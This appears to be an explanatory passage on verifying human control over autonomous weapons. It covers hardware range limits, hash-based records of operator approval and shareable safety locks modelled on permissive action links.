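Limiting a weapon's hardware rather than its software is a partial solution. An interceptor with a range of two kilometres cannot strike a port 50 kilometres away, whatever software it runs. Inspectors could check its fuel and motor without seeing any code, and the owner would need far longer to replace the motor than to change a setting. The drawback is that the owner could not also use the weapon to attack.

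In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested another way for a state to prove, after a disputed attack, that a person had approved it. The weapon's control station would record the sensor images, the operator's actions and the order to fire. A program would reduce this record to a short code called a cryptographic hash. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different hash, but nobody could work out the record from the hash alone. The attacking state would give the hash to an international body soon after the attack and keep the record secret. If another state later complained, the attacking state would hand over the record, and inspectors would recalculate the hash to check whether it matched the one submitted earlier.

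A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the state deposited the hash, but the record could still be false, because a dishonest state could program the control station to log a human approval that never happened. The method also could not stop an attack, since all the checking comes afterwards. It would still make some lies harder, because a government that had deposited no hash could not produce a convincing record weeks later, and one that had faked its records would need to keep the operators and engineers quiet.

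Horowitz looks for safety measures that a state could share without giving its rival better weapons. His model is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Sharing the design of such a lock makes an unauthorised launch less likely and adds nothing to the weapon's power. He admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be. A better target classifier would not qualify, because it would reduce mistakes but also make deliberate attacks more effective.

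Some limits are worth adopting even if neither side can verify that the other is complying. For example, requiring human approval before returning fire can stop a runaway exchange even when only one side does it. A delay before nuclear retaliation is riskier without verification, because a rival that cheats could use the time to destroy the waiting force. A government whose missiles might be destroyed within five minutes will not wait ten because its rival has promised to do the same, but it might if it had enough missiles on submarines to survive an attack.
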